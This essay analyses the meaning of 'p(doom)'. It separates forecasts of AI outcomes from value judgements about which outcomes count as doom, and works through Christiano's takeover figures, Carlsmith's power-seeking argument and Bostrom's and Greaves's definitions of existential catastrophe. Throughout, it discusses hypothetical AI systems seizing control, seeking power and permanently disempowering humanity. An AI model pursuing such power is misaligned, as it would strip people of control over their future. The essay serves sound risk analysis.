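# Evaluative and descriptive definitions of AI doom

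## What people mean by p(doom)

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's estimate of how likely artificial intelligence is to lead to a catastrophic outcome. Researchers, executives and journalists cite widely different figures. In September 2026, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* collected a few of them. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, thought doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, while Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, had put it at 99.99%. Some of that gap comes from different expectations about what AI will do, and some may come from different ideas about which futures count as "doom". The numbers alone don't show how much each contributes.

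### Probability as a degree of belief

Some probabilities are based on records of past events. Shendruk (2026) points out in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that the chance of dying in a plane crash comes from more than a hundred years of aviation data. The chance of rain tomorrow comes from physics and a long history of weather. AI has never caused a human extinction, so there is no comparable record for estimating the chance that it will.

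A subjective probability expresses how strongly one person believes something, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). It can apply to an event that will happen once or never. *Stop talking about p(doom)* (King, 2024) gives the example of saying "60% I'll go to the party tonight" instead of "I'll probably go to the party tonight". The 60% doesn't come from counting past parties. It can be read as a price, so that someone who believes a thing at 60% should think 60 pence is a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if the thing happens. Her percentages must also be consistent. If she gives 60% to going, she must give 40% to staying at home, and the percentages for any complete list of mutually exclusive possibilities must add up to 100.

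There is some reason to trust a forecaster's probabilities if the events she rates at 60% happen about six times in ten. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, explains that Philip Tetlock, who studies expert forecasting, wanted every forecast to have an objective measure and a deadline, so that people could wait and see whether it came true. Harford adds that waiting is "not wholly satisfactory" when the forecast is the death of everybody. Betting on the outcome fails too, since nobody would be left to collect. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, warn policymakers that these estimates, unlike almost every other quantitative forecast they see, do not come from a validated model or method. Even Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who recently put his own figure between 10% and 20%, told CNN that anyone who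 gives such a probability is "just making a wild guess".

All of this concerns how people arrive at the number. Even if their forecasting were excellent, they would first have to say which event they were assigning a probability to.

### From a forum comment to the front pages

The term "p(doom)" probably first appeared in May 2009, when the programmer Tim Tyler wondered why "p(doom) has apparently been so consistently overestimated" in a comment on LessWrong, a forum about human reasoning and the risks of AI. Tyler was a sceptic who suspected that people who raise the alarm enjoy playing the hero and that predictions of doom sell. His examples were the Doomsday Clock and the astronomer Martin Rees's book *Our Final Century*, so by "doom" he meant the end of the world from any cause, not just AI.

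For years the term was shorthand among LessWrong readers and AI researchers. Many of them credited it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the best-known pessimist about AI. The LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* corrects this attribution. Its writer had believed it too, then heard Yudkowsky complain about the term and wish that people would stop using it. Commenters on the post offered other explanations for the term's success. They said that their community put probabilities on everything, and that the phrase was short enough for a tweet or a shouted conversation at a party.

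The term p(doom) reached the wider public in 2023. OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 in March, and Hinton left Google and began to warn about the technology he had helped create. In July *Fast Company* ran a guide to working out one's own score. By December the *New York Times* was calling p(doom) the "morbid new statistic that is sweeping Silicon Valley", in a line that Shendruk quotes.

A second, larger wave came in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and publicly warned that the leading companies were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads research there on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend), backed him on X and wrote that he thought the chance of AI killing all humans was above 10% "within the next decade". Coxon's post had almost 165 million views when Tom's Guide's *How AI 'Could kill us all'* appeared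 that week. Two weeks later, Harford called the term "suddenly mainstream".

### One term, many events

A reader who looked the term up that month would have found several meanings. Shendruk defines doom as human extinction alone. Tom's Guide defines it as a catastrophe "severe enough to threaten human survival", which some humans might survive. Axios notes that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Academic usage also varies. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, describes "doom" as usually including extinction, civilisational collapse and the permanent disempowerment of humanity, meaning that humans lose control over their future for good.

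The related term "existential risk", or x-risk, is not much clearer. In its usual technical sense, it means the risk of an existential catastrophe, an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, by extinction or otherwise. But the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, told his readers that he would use "x-risk" for extinction by AI alone. Most people use the term without saying which sense they mean.

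King's essay has the fullest list of other ways the meaning can vary. P(doom) may be the probability that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years, or within 80 to 200 years. It may be the probability that, if artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) arrives, we die soon afterward. It may also be the probability that we die soon after the arrival of superintelligence, which would far surpass us, if that arrives. King estimates that there are about ten more readings. He notes that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means the chance that AI will ever kill us, and that many others use the term more broadly to include nuclear war and climate change.

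These differences affect the figure. Someone who believes that today's language models are a dead end, but that real AGI would be very hard to control, can consistently hold a low p(doom) for 2030 and a high one for 2100. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, gave 50% in October 2026, on the condition that somebody builds superintelligence. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, gave about 20% in 2023, but his figure already included a one-in-two chance that AI would reach human-level ability within a decade. The two figures alone therefore don't show that Irving is more pessimistic than Bengio. A commenter on King's post added that p(doom) also depends on what humanity does about the danger in the meantime, a condition that people rarely state.

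Definitions also differ in which causes they count. Bengio counted both people turning AI against humanity and AI turning against humanity on its own. In October 2026, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson more broadly included every way humans might doom themselves with AI playing a causal role. He gave a probability of 5% to 50%, depending on the definition of doom.

A person's p(doom) may or may not take other people's views into account. King distinguishes an "inside view", the conclusion of a person's own reasoning, from the final estimate they reach after allowing for the chance that others know better. In 2024, Hinton's inside view was above 50% and his final estimate was 10% to 20%.

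Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, avoided much of this trouble by publishing separate figures for separate events, which appear in *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model*. He gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control of the world without human consent. He gave a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, with 11 points from takeover and 9 from other causes, such as more destructive war or terrorism. He gave a 46% chance that humanity would have "somehow irreversibly messed up our future" within the same ten years. Headlines and online lists turned these figures into a single p(doom) of 50%.

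Careful writers also make minor errors of this kind, which change what an estimate refers to. Shendruk defines doom as extinction and then lists Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, at 10–25%. But according to Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*, Amodei gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean that everyone dies. Shendruk also changes Hubinger's "within the next decade" to "by 2030", which moves his deadline about six years earlier. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites the philosopher Toby Ord for a one-in-six probability of human extinction by 2100, with AI contributing about 10 percentage points. But Ord's figure covers existential catastrophes of every kind, of which extinction is only one.

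The confusion was perhaps smaller in the early days. Another commenter on King's essay recalls that in the classic scenarios AI would improve itself very fast and seize a decisive advantage, so doom "soon after AGI" and doom "ever" meant nearly the same thing. People now worry about a much wider range of dangers. A participant in the LessWrong discussion compares the result to two people at a party who both report an average of "seven" without saying what they averaged, and go home believing that they agree.

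### Describing a future and judging it

Asking the speaker what she meant could clear up most of the items on King's list, such as the year by which doom would happen, its causes, and whether the probability is conditional on AGI arriving. Her answers are facts about what she had in mind, so she need not defend them. What counts as doom is harder to settle, because the answer depends on what she values as well as on what she expects.

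"Forty people will come to the party, and the music will go on until three" is a descriptive claim, which anyone who stays long enough can check. "It will be a good party" is an evaluative claim, a judgement of how good or bad something is. Suppose two friends agree entirely about the guests, the music and the hour, but one puts the probability of a good party at 90% and the other, who likes quiet conversation, puts it at 10%. They have made the same forecast of what will happen, so learning more about the guest list would not settle their disagreement.

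Some words describe and evaluate at the same time. Calling a jailer cruel, for example, both reports that he makes prisoners suffer and condemns him for it. Philosophers call such words thick terms, and "doom" and "catastrophe" are among them. Both mean that something vast and probably irreversible happens, and that it is terrible. P(doom) is therefore the probability of an event defined partly by a value judgement, although readers expect a probability to refer to a plainly described event.

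Philosophers dispute whether one can always separate the factual part of a thick term from its judgement, but people have tried to define doom by one or the other. A descriptive definition, such as Shendruk's, uses facts that an observer could check, like the number of people alive. An evaluative definition uses how good or bad the outcome is, as Amodei's "really, really badly" does. "The destruction of humanity's long-term potential" is also evaluative, though it sounds more technical, because one has to decide which possible futures were worth having before calling their loss a loss of potential.

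Many definitions are partly descriptive and partly evaluative. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes endpoints ranging from recoverable disruption through irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment to extinction. It defines extinction as the disappearance of all living humans, which can be checked by counting. But it defines disempowerment as the permanent loss of "meaningful influence" and collapse as the permanent loss of "sufficient capacity". Two observers who agree on the facts could still disagree about what counts as "meaningful" or "sufficient".

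### Six classes of future

To separate the forecast from the judgement it helps to have a fixed list of futures that people can first assign probabilities to and then judge. Six outcome classes cover the cases in dispute:

1. All humans die and nothing of value follows. The stock example is the superintelligent machine that turns all matter on Earth, people included, into paper clips.
2. AI successors replace humanity, and they flourish. This is succession: the successors carry civilisation on without us.
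3. AI takes control by force, and humans live on under it, perhaps kept as pets, as some people quoted in Hindustan Times' explainer have speculated.
4. Humans hand control to AI by consent and live well. Critics of such a handover think of the film *WALL-E*, in which comfortable people have forgotten how to run anything.
5. Humans stay in control, but the future holds very little of its potential value. A permanent worldwide dictatorship would belong here, and so would a collapse from which civilisation never recovers.
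6. Humans stay in control and the future goes well.

The borders between the classes are not perfectly sharp. Humans might lose control gradually, without force and without anyone agreeing to it, and that future would fall between classes 3 and 4. Every description except that of class 3 also uses evaluative words, such as "flourish", "live well" or "potential value". An observer could check who is alive and who gives the orders, but it would be harder to observe whether the successors in class 2 flourish, and some people doubt that machines could flourish at all.

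A forecast divides 100 percentage points among the six classes. A verdict is a judgement about whether a class counts as doom, and a person's p(doom) is the sum of the points in the classes she counts. Nobody counts class 6, and almost everybody counts class 1. A commenter on King's essay named negative utilitarians as an exception for class 1, since they care only about reducing suffering and so ought to welcome a painless end to everything.

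People disagree about whether classes 2 to 5 count as doom, and the definitions already quoted classify them differently. Under Shendruk's definition, class 2 is doom no matter how good the successors are, because no humans remain, while a lasting dictatorship in class 5 is not doom, because humans survive. Under a definition based on lost potential, both answers could reverse. The definition in *The AI Risk Spectrum* also includes class 3 and arguably class 4, since people who permanently give up control have lost it even if they are content. Someone who changed their mind about whether any one of these classes counts as doom would change their p(doom) without having learned anything new about AI. A stated p(doom) therefore reflects both what a person expects to happen and which outcomes they judge to be doom.

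## How one forecast yields several p(doom) figures

In symbols, a person's p(doom) is

p(doom) = Σ P(o) · d(o)

Here o is an outcome class, P(o) is the probability she gives it, and d(o) is 1 if she counts it as doom and 0 if she doesn't. The sum Σ covers all six classes, but multiplying by d(o) leaves only the probabilities of the classes she counts as doom.

### One invented forecast, four figures

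Maya, a fictional forecaster, has divided 100 points among the six classes. The table applies four sets of verdicts to her forecast.

| Outcome class | Maya's forecast | Only class 1 counts | Human extinction counts | Any loss of human control counts | Everything short of class 6 counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. All humans die, nothing of value follows | 5% | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2. AI successors replace humanity and flourish | 10% | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
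| 3. AI takes control by force, humans live on | 10% | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 4. Humans hand over control and live well | 25% | 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| 5. Humans keep control, little potential value | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 6. Humans keep control, the future goes well | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **p(doom)** | | **5%** | **15%** | **50%** | **70%** |

Maya's forecast for AI is the same in all four cases. A journalist would make her look like an optimist by quoting only the 5%, or like a pessimist by quoting only the 70%.

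Whether Maya counts class 4 as doom makes the largest difference, moving her figure by 25 points. If she instead learned something alarming, doubled her probability for class 1 and took the extra points from class 6, her figure would rise by only 5 points. Even if everybody counts class 1 and nobody counts class 6, there are sixteen possible combinations of the four classes in between. For example, if Maya objected to tyranny and waste but not to successors or a comfortable handover, she would count classes 1, 3 and 5 and report 35%.

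### Doom by degrees

With only 1 and 0 to choose from, Maya has to treat every doomed future as equally bad. She may think that life as an AI's pet would be bad but much better than an empty planet. She can express this with a share of potential value, which is how good a future is as a fraction of the best that humanity could have reached. Suppose she gives classes 1 to 6 shares of 0, 0.5, 0.2, 0.8, 0.05 and 0.9. For each class she then multiplies the probability by the share that is missing:

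5 × 1 + 10 × 0.5 + 10 × 0.8 + 25 × 0.2 + 20 × 0.95 + 30 × 0.1 = 45

Her expected loss is 45% of the future's potential value. Class 5 accounts for 19 of those 45 percentage points, nearly four times as many as class 1. The comfortable handover in class 4 accounts for only 5, although it added 25 points to her p(doom) when she counted it as doom. Even class 6 adds 3 points, because she thinks a future that goes well would still fall a little short of the best one.

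The 45% is an average loss across futures, not the chance of a disaster. Someone who gave a perfect future 55% probability and an empty one 45% would report the same loss. Maya can get a probability by choosing a cut-off, which is also a value judgement. If she counts any future with less than a tenth of its potential value as doom, classes 1 and 5 qualify and her p(doom) is 25%. If she sets the cut-off at a quarter, class 3 also qualifies and the figure is 35%.

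All of this assumes that Maya knows her own values. If she is unsure, for instance, whether a civilisation of machines would be worth anything, d(o) can be her credence, or degree of belief, that the outcome is bad. Suppose she remains certain about classes 1 and 6 but has a credence of 0.5 that class 2 is bad, 0.9 for class 3, 0.2 for class 4 and 0.9 for class 5. Her p(doom) is then 5 + 5 + 9 + 5 + 18 = 42%.

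A credence of 0.5 and a share of 0.5 look the same in the arithmetic but express different beliefs. If Maya gives flourishing successors a share of 0.5, she is confident that their future would be half as good as the best one. If she gives them a credence of 0.5, she thinks the loss of humanity might be a catastrophe or might be fine, and can't tell which. A good argument in ethics, or a discovery about whether machines have experiences, could move that credence towards 0 or 1 without changing her forecast of who will be alive.

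### Splitting a disagreement in two

When two people report different figures, the formula can separate the part of the gap that comes from their forecasts from the part that comes from their verdicts. Call the two people Ana and Ben, and write P₁, d₁ and p₁ for Ana's forecast, verdicts and p(doom), and P₂, d₂ and p₂ for Ben's. Then

p₁ − p₂ = Σ (P₁ − P₂) · d₁ + Σ P₂ · (d₁ − d₂)

This follows from subtracting Ben's total, Σ P₂ · d₂, from Ana's, Σ P₁ · d₁, then subtracting and adding back Σ P₂ · d₁, the figure Ben would report if he kept his forecast but used Ana's verdicts. The sum containing P₁ − P₂ is the forecast part, the gap that would remain if both used Ana's verdicts. The sum containing d₁ − d₂ is the verdict part, the change in Ben's figure if he adopted her verdicts.

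Suppose that Ana and Ben, who are also fictional, both report 30%. Ana gives 30% to class 1 (extinction), 10% to class 4 (a comfortable handover) and 60% to class 6, and she counts only class 1 as doom. Ben gives 5% to class 1, 25% to class 4 and 70% to class 6, and he counts both class 1 and class 4 as doom. The gap between their figures is zero because the forecast part and the verdict part cancel. The forecast part is +25 points, because Ana's probability for class 1 is 25 points higher than Ben's. The verdict part is −25 points, because Ben's figure would fall by 25 points if he stopped counting class 4 as doom. They report the same figure even though Ana thinks extinction is three times as likely as a comfortable handover and Ben thinks the handover is five times as likely as extinction.

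The size of each part depends on the order of the swap. Starting from Ana's forecast under Ben's verdicts is equally legitimate, and it makes the forecast part (30 − 5) + (10 − 25) = +10 and the verdict part −10. The two orders differ by 15 points, all from class 4, where Ana and Ben disagree about both how likely the outcome is and whether it counts. Class 1 contributes 25 points either way, since they disagree only about its probability. Averaging the two orders would only be a convention for dividing the 15 points.

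### Paul Christiano's overlapping figures

Few people publish enough detail for this kind of analysis. Christiano's figures from 2023 come closest. He gave 22% for AI takeover, 20% for most humans dying within ten years of powerful AI, and 46% for an irreversibly messed-up future. These outcomes overlap, so adding the figures would count some outcomes more than once. He also published a finer breakdown, which can be used to separate them into outcomes that don't overlap.

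| What happens | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takeover, and most humans die within the ten years | 11% |
| AI takeover, without most humans dying in that time | 11% |
| No takeover, but most humans die anyway | 9% |
| No takeover or mass death, but the future is ruined in another way | 15% |
| None of these | 54% |

Someone who means mass death by "doom" would take 20% from this table, and someone who means takeover would take 22%. The figures are close, but outcomes with both takeover and mass death account for only 11 points of each. The probability of at least one of the two is 31%. Adding the other ways of ruining the future, such as a permanent dystopia, unwise commitments or people driving themselves crazy, brings the total to 46%.

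None of these figures is the probability of extinction. Christiano explained in the discussion that by "most humans" he meant more than half. He also wouldn't describe the 9% as death "from AI", because it includes cases where AI speeds up change in the world and something else kills people soon afterwards. The 54% isn't the probability of a good future. One reader objected that a dictatorship could last for an extremely long time and still end, in which case the future would be neither good nor irreversibly ruined.

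Christiano's definition of takeover contains a judgement about values. It covers worlds governed by AI systems in which people failed to build AI that would "share our values or care a lot about helping us". The definition doesn't mention consent, so it could include a handover that people agreed to and would regret, as well as a seizure of power by force. It leaves out worlds governed by AI systems that do share our values, which would presumably fall in the 54%. Someone who counts any loss of human control as doom therefore can't work out their own figure from Christiano's numbers, because he didn't give a probability for benevolent AI rule.

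He added that a takeover might not be an objectively terrible future, though he expected it to be pretty bad on average. Still, he counted all 22 points towards his 46%. Giving takeover half weight would have made the total 35%. He asked readers to treat his percentages as having "0.5 significant figures", since he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. That variation is about as large as the difference between his 31% and 46%, so small gaps in the table mean little.

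A commenter on his post made a similar breakdown, first setting aside 33% for futures that fit none of the other categories. Of the remaining 67 points, a tenth went to catastrophic misuse, such as AI-designed weapons. The rest split 60 to 40 between people solving alignment first and AI taking over the world first. This gives 24% for takeover, 31% for doom (takeover plus misuse), 36% for a fine outcome and 33% for "???". The commenter also thought many humans would live "pretty reasonable lives" in about half of the takeovers, and so put the chance of everyone dying at only 15–20%. The 31% therefore depends on judging a takeover to be doom even when people live reasonably well under it.

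The 33 points marked "???" have no verdict, so the commenter's p(doom) could be anywhere from 31% to 64%. If those points split in the same proportions as the other 67, it would be 46%, the same as Christiano's total. But 36 of the 46 points would come from takeover and 10 from misuse, whereas Christiano had 22 from takeover and 24 from everything else. Both people count the same kinds of outcome as doom, and the differences between their forecasts cancel out in the total. The commenter said the main difference was that they were more sceptical about catastrophes without a takeover, because they thought the world was robust and hard to derail. They also suspected that the two sets of numbers looked similar mostly because explicit probabilities carry little information on such a subject.

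### Carlsmith's last premise

Christiano's definition of takeover mixes a forecast with a judgement. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) states the judgement separately. Joe Carlsmith, then at the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, wanted to estimate the chance that by 2070 people would lose control of AI systems that then sought power and brought about an existential catastrophe. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as research, strategy and persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could gain from power over people.

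His argument has six premises. He gave each one a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true, so he could multiply the probabilities to get the chance that all six hold. Open Philanthropy then asked outside readers to give their own probabilities. One of them, Aschenbrenner (2021), disputed the last premise in particular in *Alignment report reviewer questions*. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same premises to a group of superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events, and published their median answers.

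| Premise | Carlsmith | Aschenbrenner | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems become possible and affordable to build by 2070 | 65% | 25% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than power-seeking ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Some of those deployed seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 65% | 25% |
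| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all humans | 40% | 20% | 5% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 50% | 40% |
| **All six (product)** | **5.1%** | **0.5%** | **0.2%** |

In the original version of *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith's first five premises give a 5.4% chance of disempowerment, and the sixth reduces this to 5.1%. In the formula, P(o) is 5.4% and d(o) is a credence of 0.95. He admitted that he hadn't thought about the sixth premise very much. In May 2022, he raised his overall estimate to more than 10% without revising the individual steps in print. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) also treats permanent disempowerment and existential catastrophe as two claims that each need support.

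Carlsmith loosely defined an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures human civilisation could realistically reach. He noted that a more exact definition, based on the expected value of the future, could count the mere news that the universe is smaller than we thought as an existential catastrophe. He also restricted the sixth premise to unintended disempowerment. He wrote that sharing power with AI systems might turn out to be right, but that people should choose it knowingly. His argument therefore doesn't settle whether the voluntary handover in class 4 would be a catastrophe.

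Aschenbrenner gave two reasons for cutting the 95% to 50%. First, he thought people would fight hard against an AI with terrible goals and would probably win, so an AI that did gain control would probably be only slightly misaligned. His example was an AI that maximised GDP, properly understood, but neglected opera. He compared the most likely result to a party one dislikes winning an election. Second, he thought AI might well have better values than ours. He argued that evolution, though crude, produced creatures with a sophisticated morality, so training might do the same for AI.

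In comments printed within Aschenbrenner's review, Carlsmith rejected both reasons. He replied that in most worlds where the first five premises hold, people would have wanted to stop what was happening and been unable to. He also doubted that the AI's values would be close enough to ours. GDP and welfare are correlated now, but he expected that a powerful system pushing GDP to its limit would end the correlation. He saw no reason why training an AI to maximise website clicks should give it anything like human morality, and suspected that his disagreement with Aschenbrenner on this point was about the nature of morality.

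The two reasons affect different parts of the formula. Whether the winning AI will be slightly or severely misaligned is a question about what will happen, so it belongs in the forecast. Whether its values would be better than ours depends partly on what one thinks "better" means, and that part belongs in the verdict. The 50% combines the two, so Premise 6 is partly a forecast, although it comes closer to a pure value judgement than any other step.

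The judgement can also affect an earlier premise. Aschenbrenner explained that when he gave 20% to premise 5, he was mostly counting only catastrophic disempowerment. If he had included milder kinds, he would have given premise 6 less than 50%. To the extent that he had already excluded the milder cases from premise 5, he discounted for them a second time with his 50%, which made his total too low. Two people who differed only in which premise they used to exclude the milder cases could give very different probabilities for premises 5 and 6 and still get the same product.

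A critic could also accept the first five premises and reject the sixth entirely on moral grounds. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) lists several ways to do this. A critic could hold that adding good lives for people who would otherwise never exist doesn't make the world better, so their absence is no loss. They could also fear that our descendants would suffer, or think that the beings who replaced us might be wiser and more numerous. Each of these views would push d(o), and therefore the product, towards 0, however certain the disempowerment was. Thorstad's own objection is to a different claim, that AI systems with many different goals would all seek power.

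The superforecasters' answers show how much the order of the split can matter. Their medians for the first five premises multiply to about 0.5%, against Carlsmith's 5.4%. If we measure the effect of that difference using Carlsmith's 95% for the verdict, the verdict accounts for only about 6% of the gap between the full products, because changing it hardly alters the total when the first five premises multiply to only 0.5%. If we use the superforecasters' 40% instead, the verdict accounts for about 60% of the gap. The medians are only a rough guide to any one superforecaster's beliefs, and the group's direct estimate for all six premises together was 1%, about five times the product of the medians.

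Carlsmith wrote that the superforecasters' reviews had changed his views only a little. He felt even less inclined to defer to them on premise 6, which he saw as largely a matter of philosophy and ethics. A good record of predicting elections and wars is a much better reason to trust someone's forecasts than to adopt their view of which futures are bad. But premise 6 also depends on how an AI would behave once it was in charge, and the superforecasters' record is still some reason to trust them on that.

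## When survival with little value counts as doom

Carlsmith's definition of existential catastrophe doesn't require anyone to die, and Christiano's 46% probability of an irreversibly messed-up future includes worlds in which most people survive. Anyone who gives a p(doom) of this kind has to choose a baseline to compare the future with and a threshold for how large a loss counts as doom.

### Four ways to lose a future

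The idea goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. The theft of a car is personal and endurable, a fatal crash is personal and terminal, and a genocide is local and terminal. "Terminal" doesn't have to mean deadly, since his examples of terminal harm to one person include a lifetime prison sentence. An existential risk is both global and terminal, because the outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He divided such outcomes into four kinds:

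1. Bangs. Intelligent life from Earth goes extinct in a fairly sudden disaster. In one of his examples, someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the Solar System into a giant calculator.
2. Crunches. Human life goes on, but humanity never develops into "posthumanity", a civilisation of beings with far greater abilities than ours. Civilisation might collapse after using up the most accessible coal and oil, for instance, and be unable to rebuild.
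3. Shrieks. Posthumanity arrives but achieves only an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable. A mind copied onto a computer might make itself superintelligent, for instance, and then run the world to suit itself.
4. Whimpers. A posthuman civilisation gradually loses nearly everything we value. In a race to colonise space, colonists who spent everything on launching more colony ships might displace those who spent anything on living well.

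Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the total chance of existential disaster below 25%. That total covers all four of his kinds of disaster, and only one of them, a bang, has to kill everyone.

Bostrom ranks the other three with extinction on the grounds that extinction is so bad mainly because it removes the future. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the bigger difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years. If he was right, an event that left people alive but took away that future would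 be nearly as bad as extinction.

In 2013 Bostrom also replaced his four categories with new ones based on "technological maturity", the point at which a civilisation's productivity and control over nature come close to the maximum feasible. Humanity might go extinct before reaching it, survive without ever reaching it (permanent stagnation), reach it in a "dismally and irremediably flawed" way (flawed realisation), or reach it with good prospects and then ruin them (subsequent ruination). He wrote that extinction and stagnation are descriptive categories, while the other two require a value judgement.

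This changed how he treated extinction. In 2002 Bostrom assumed that being alive is no worse than not existing, and said that if this were false, a decision by humanity to end itself shouldn't count as an existential disaster. In 2013 he counted every premature extinction, even though some theories of value would regard some extinctions as fairly benign. Stagnation also counts. A peaceful farming society that lasted until the Sun made the Earth uninhabitable would be an existential catastrophe, however happy the farmers were, because it never reached technological maturity.

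### What "potential" could mean

The philosopher Toby Ord shortened the definition in 2020 to "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He left out extinction because an extinct humanity has no potential left. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves tested several readings of "potential" on invented cases to examine what the word has to mean for such definitions to work.

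One reading identifies humanity's potential with the best future that is still possible. But almost nothing ever becomes strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a freak quantum fluctuation could in principle reassemble humanity. Greaves also imagined a worldwide dictatorship that has about a 1% chance of being overthrown and otherwise lasts until humans die out. The best possible future is still as good as it was before the dictators took over, so on this reading humanity has lost no potential.

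Another reading defines potential as how well things would go if humanity followed the best possible course of action. But many outcomes are catastrophic because humanity won't act well. This reading assumes that everyone acts wisely, so it excludes the permanent dictatorship, one of the main cases the definition should cover.

Greaves concluded that potential is best understood as expected value, which is the average value of all the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. On this reading, talking about potential adds nothing, and she preferred to define existential catastrophe by expected value directly. In simplified notation, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

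E(now) − E(C) > α · (E(now) − E(X))

E(now) is the expected value of the future given present evidence, E(C) is its expected value if C happened, and E(X) is its expected value if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. The bracket on the right is therefore the expected value that humanity's survival adds, and α is the fraction of that value that must be lost.

Suppose the future now has an expected value of 100, painless extinction is worth 0, and a permanent dictatorship is worth 2. A dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown, which would restore a future worth 100, is then worth 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 100 = 2.98. Humanity has lost about 97% of its expected value, which counts as a catastrophe whether the threshold α is 50% or 90%. Because the formula uses only differences in value from painless extinction, it doesn't require deciding which future has a value of exactly zero.

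Greaves distinguished events that cause a loss from events that only reveal one. In another of her cases, dictators use powerful AI to make their rule permanent but keep this secret, and people live in hope until they find out. The discovery makes the future look far worse, so a definition based on how bad the news is would count the discovery as an existential catastrophe. Greaves preferred to say that the takeover was the catastrophe and the discovery only revealed it. She therefore calculated E(C) by asking how things would go if C happened, without changing her beliefs about anything that C doesn't cause.

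She also required the loss to be permanent. Without that condition, a sadist who created and tortured an astronomical number of people this century could cause an existential catastrophe even if life returned to normal in 2200. She preferred to define an existential catastrophe as an event that permanently destroys a large fraction of humanity's expected value. She accepted that others might reasonably prefer a definition based on actual value, but under that definition nobody could be sure at the time whether a takeover was a catastrophe, because it might turn out to be short-lived.

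### The Solar System or the galaxies

Suppose that AI takes control of the roughly four billion galaxies that a civilisation starting from Earth could reach, but leaves the Solar System to humanity, whose members live long, healthy and free lives there. Suppose also that the AI does nothing worthwhile with the galaxies, which sets aside the separate question of whether the flourishing of a machine civilisation would count.

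This future is wonderful compared with today's world but an almost total loss compared with the best attainable future. In 2013 Bostrom estimated that a billion people living on Earth for a billion years would add up to 10¹⁶ lives of normal length, or about 10¹⁸ years of life. His lower bound for biological humans spread across the reachable universe was 10³⁴ years of life. Even if the whole Solar System could support a million times as much human life as the Earth, the total would be one ten-billionth of that bound. His lower bound for minds running on computers was 10⁵⁴ years, which makes the Solar System's share smaller still.

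Greaves's formula uses a third baseline, the value humanity can expect now, which depends on the forecast. If someone gives humans a 5% chance of getting the galaxies, the expected value is still enormous, and losing the galaxies would remove nearly all of it. They would have to put the chance at around one in ten billion or lower to avoid that conclusion. In practice, if value is proportional to years of life, the formula almost always gives the same result in this case as the best-attainable baseline.

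A forecaster could therefore give a p(doom) of 20% and a 90–98% chance of existential catastrophe without contradicting herself. She might assign 20% to extinction and other horrors, 70–78% to futures in which people live comfortably but AI holds nearly everything, and 2–10% to futures in which humanity keeps its prospects. People who make this argument worry that even if she means the 20% only as a claim about horrors, listeners will take it as reassurance about the other 80%. The argument doesn't establish how many forecasters hold such a view.

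There are good arguments for both baselines. Most people compare the future with the present, so missing out on other galaxies feels very different to them from losing their homes. The word "existential" also suggests destruction. A war is existential for a country if it might wipe the country out, and few people would use the word for a war that only limited its growth. Even without AI, humans might decide that settling other galaxies was too expensive, and it would be odd to call them doomed if they were content without doing so.

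On the other hand, a child whose guardian spends her inheritance before she is old enough to know about it has lost something, even though she is no poorer than she was the day before. As far as anyone knows, no other civilisation has a claim on most of those galaxies. If people can still avoid handing them over to AI by preparing more carefully before building it, losing them is a preventable mistake.

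The disagreement is often about whether a future with more good lives is better. Bostrom assumed, for simplicity, that a life usually has positive value, that two similar lives have twice the value of one, and that it doesn't matter when people live or whether they would otherwise have existed. Under those assumptions, a future with ten billion times as many good lives is ten billion times as good. Someone who cares more about how well people live, or about whether humanity continues, may think that a future confined to the Solar System would contain most of what matters.

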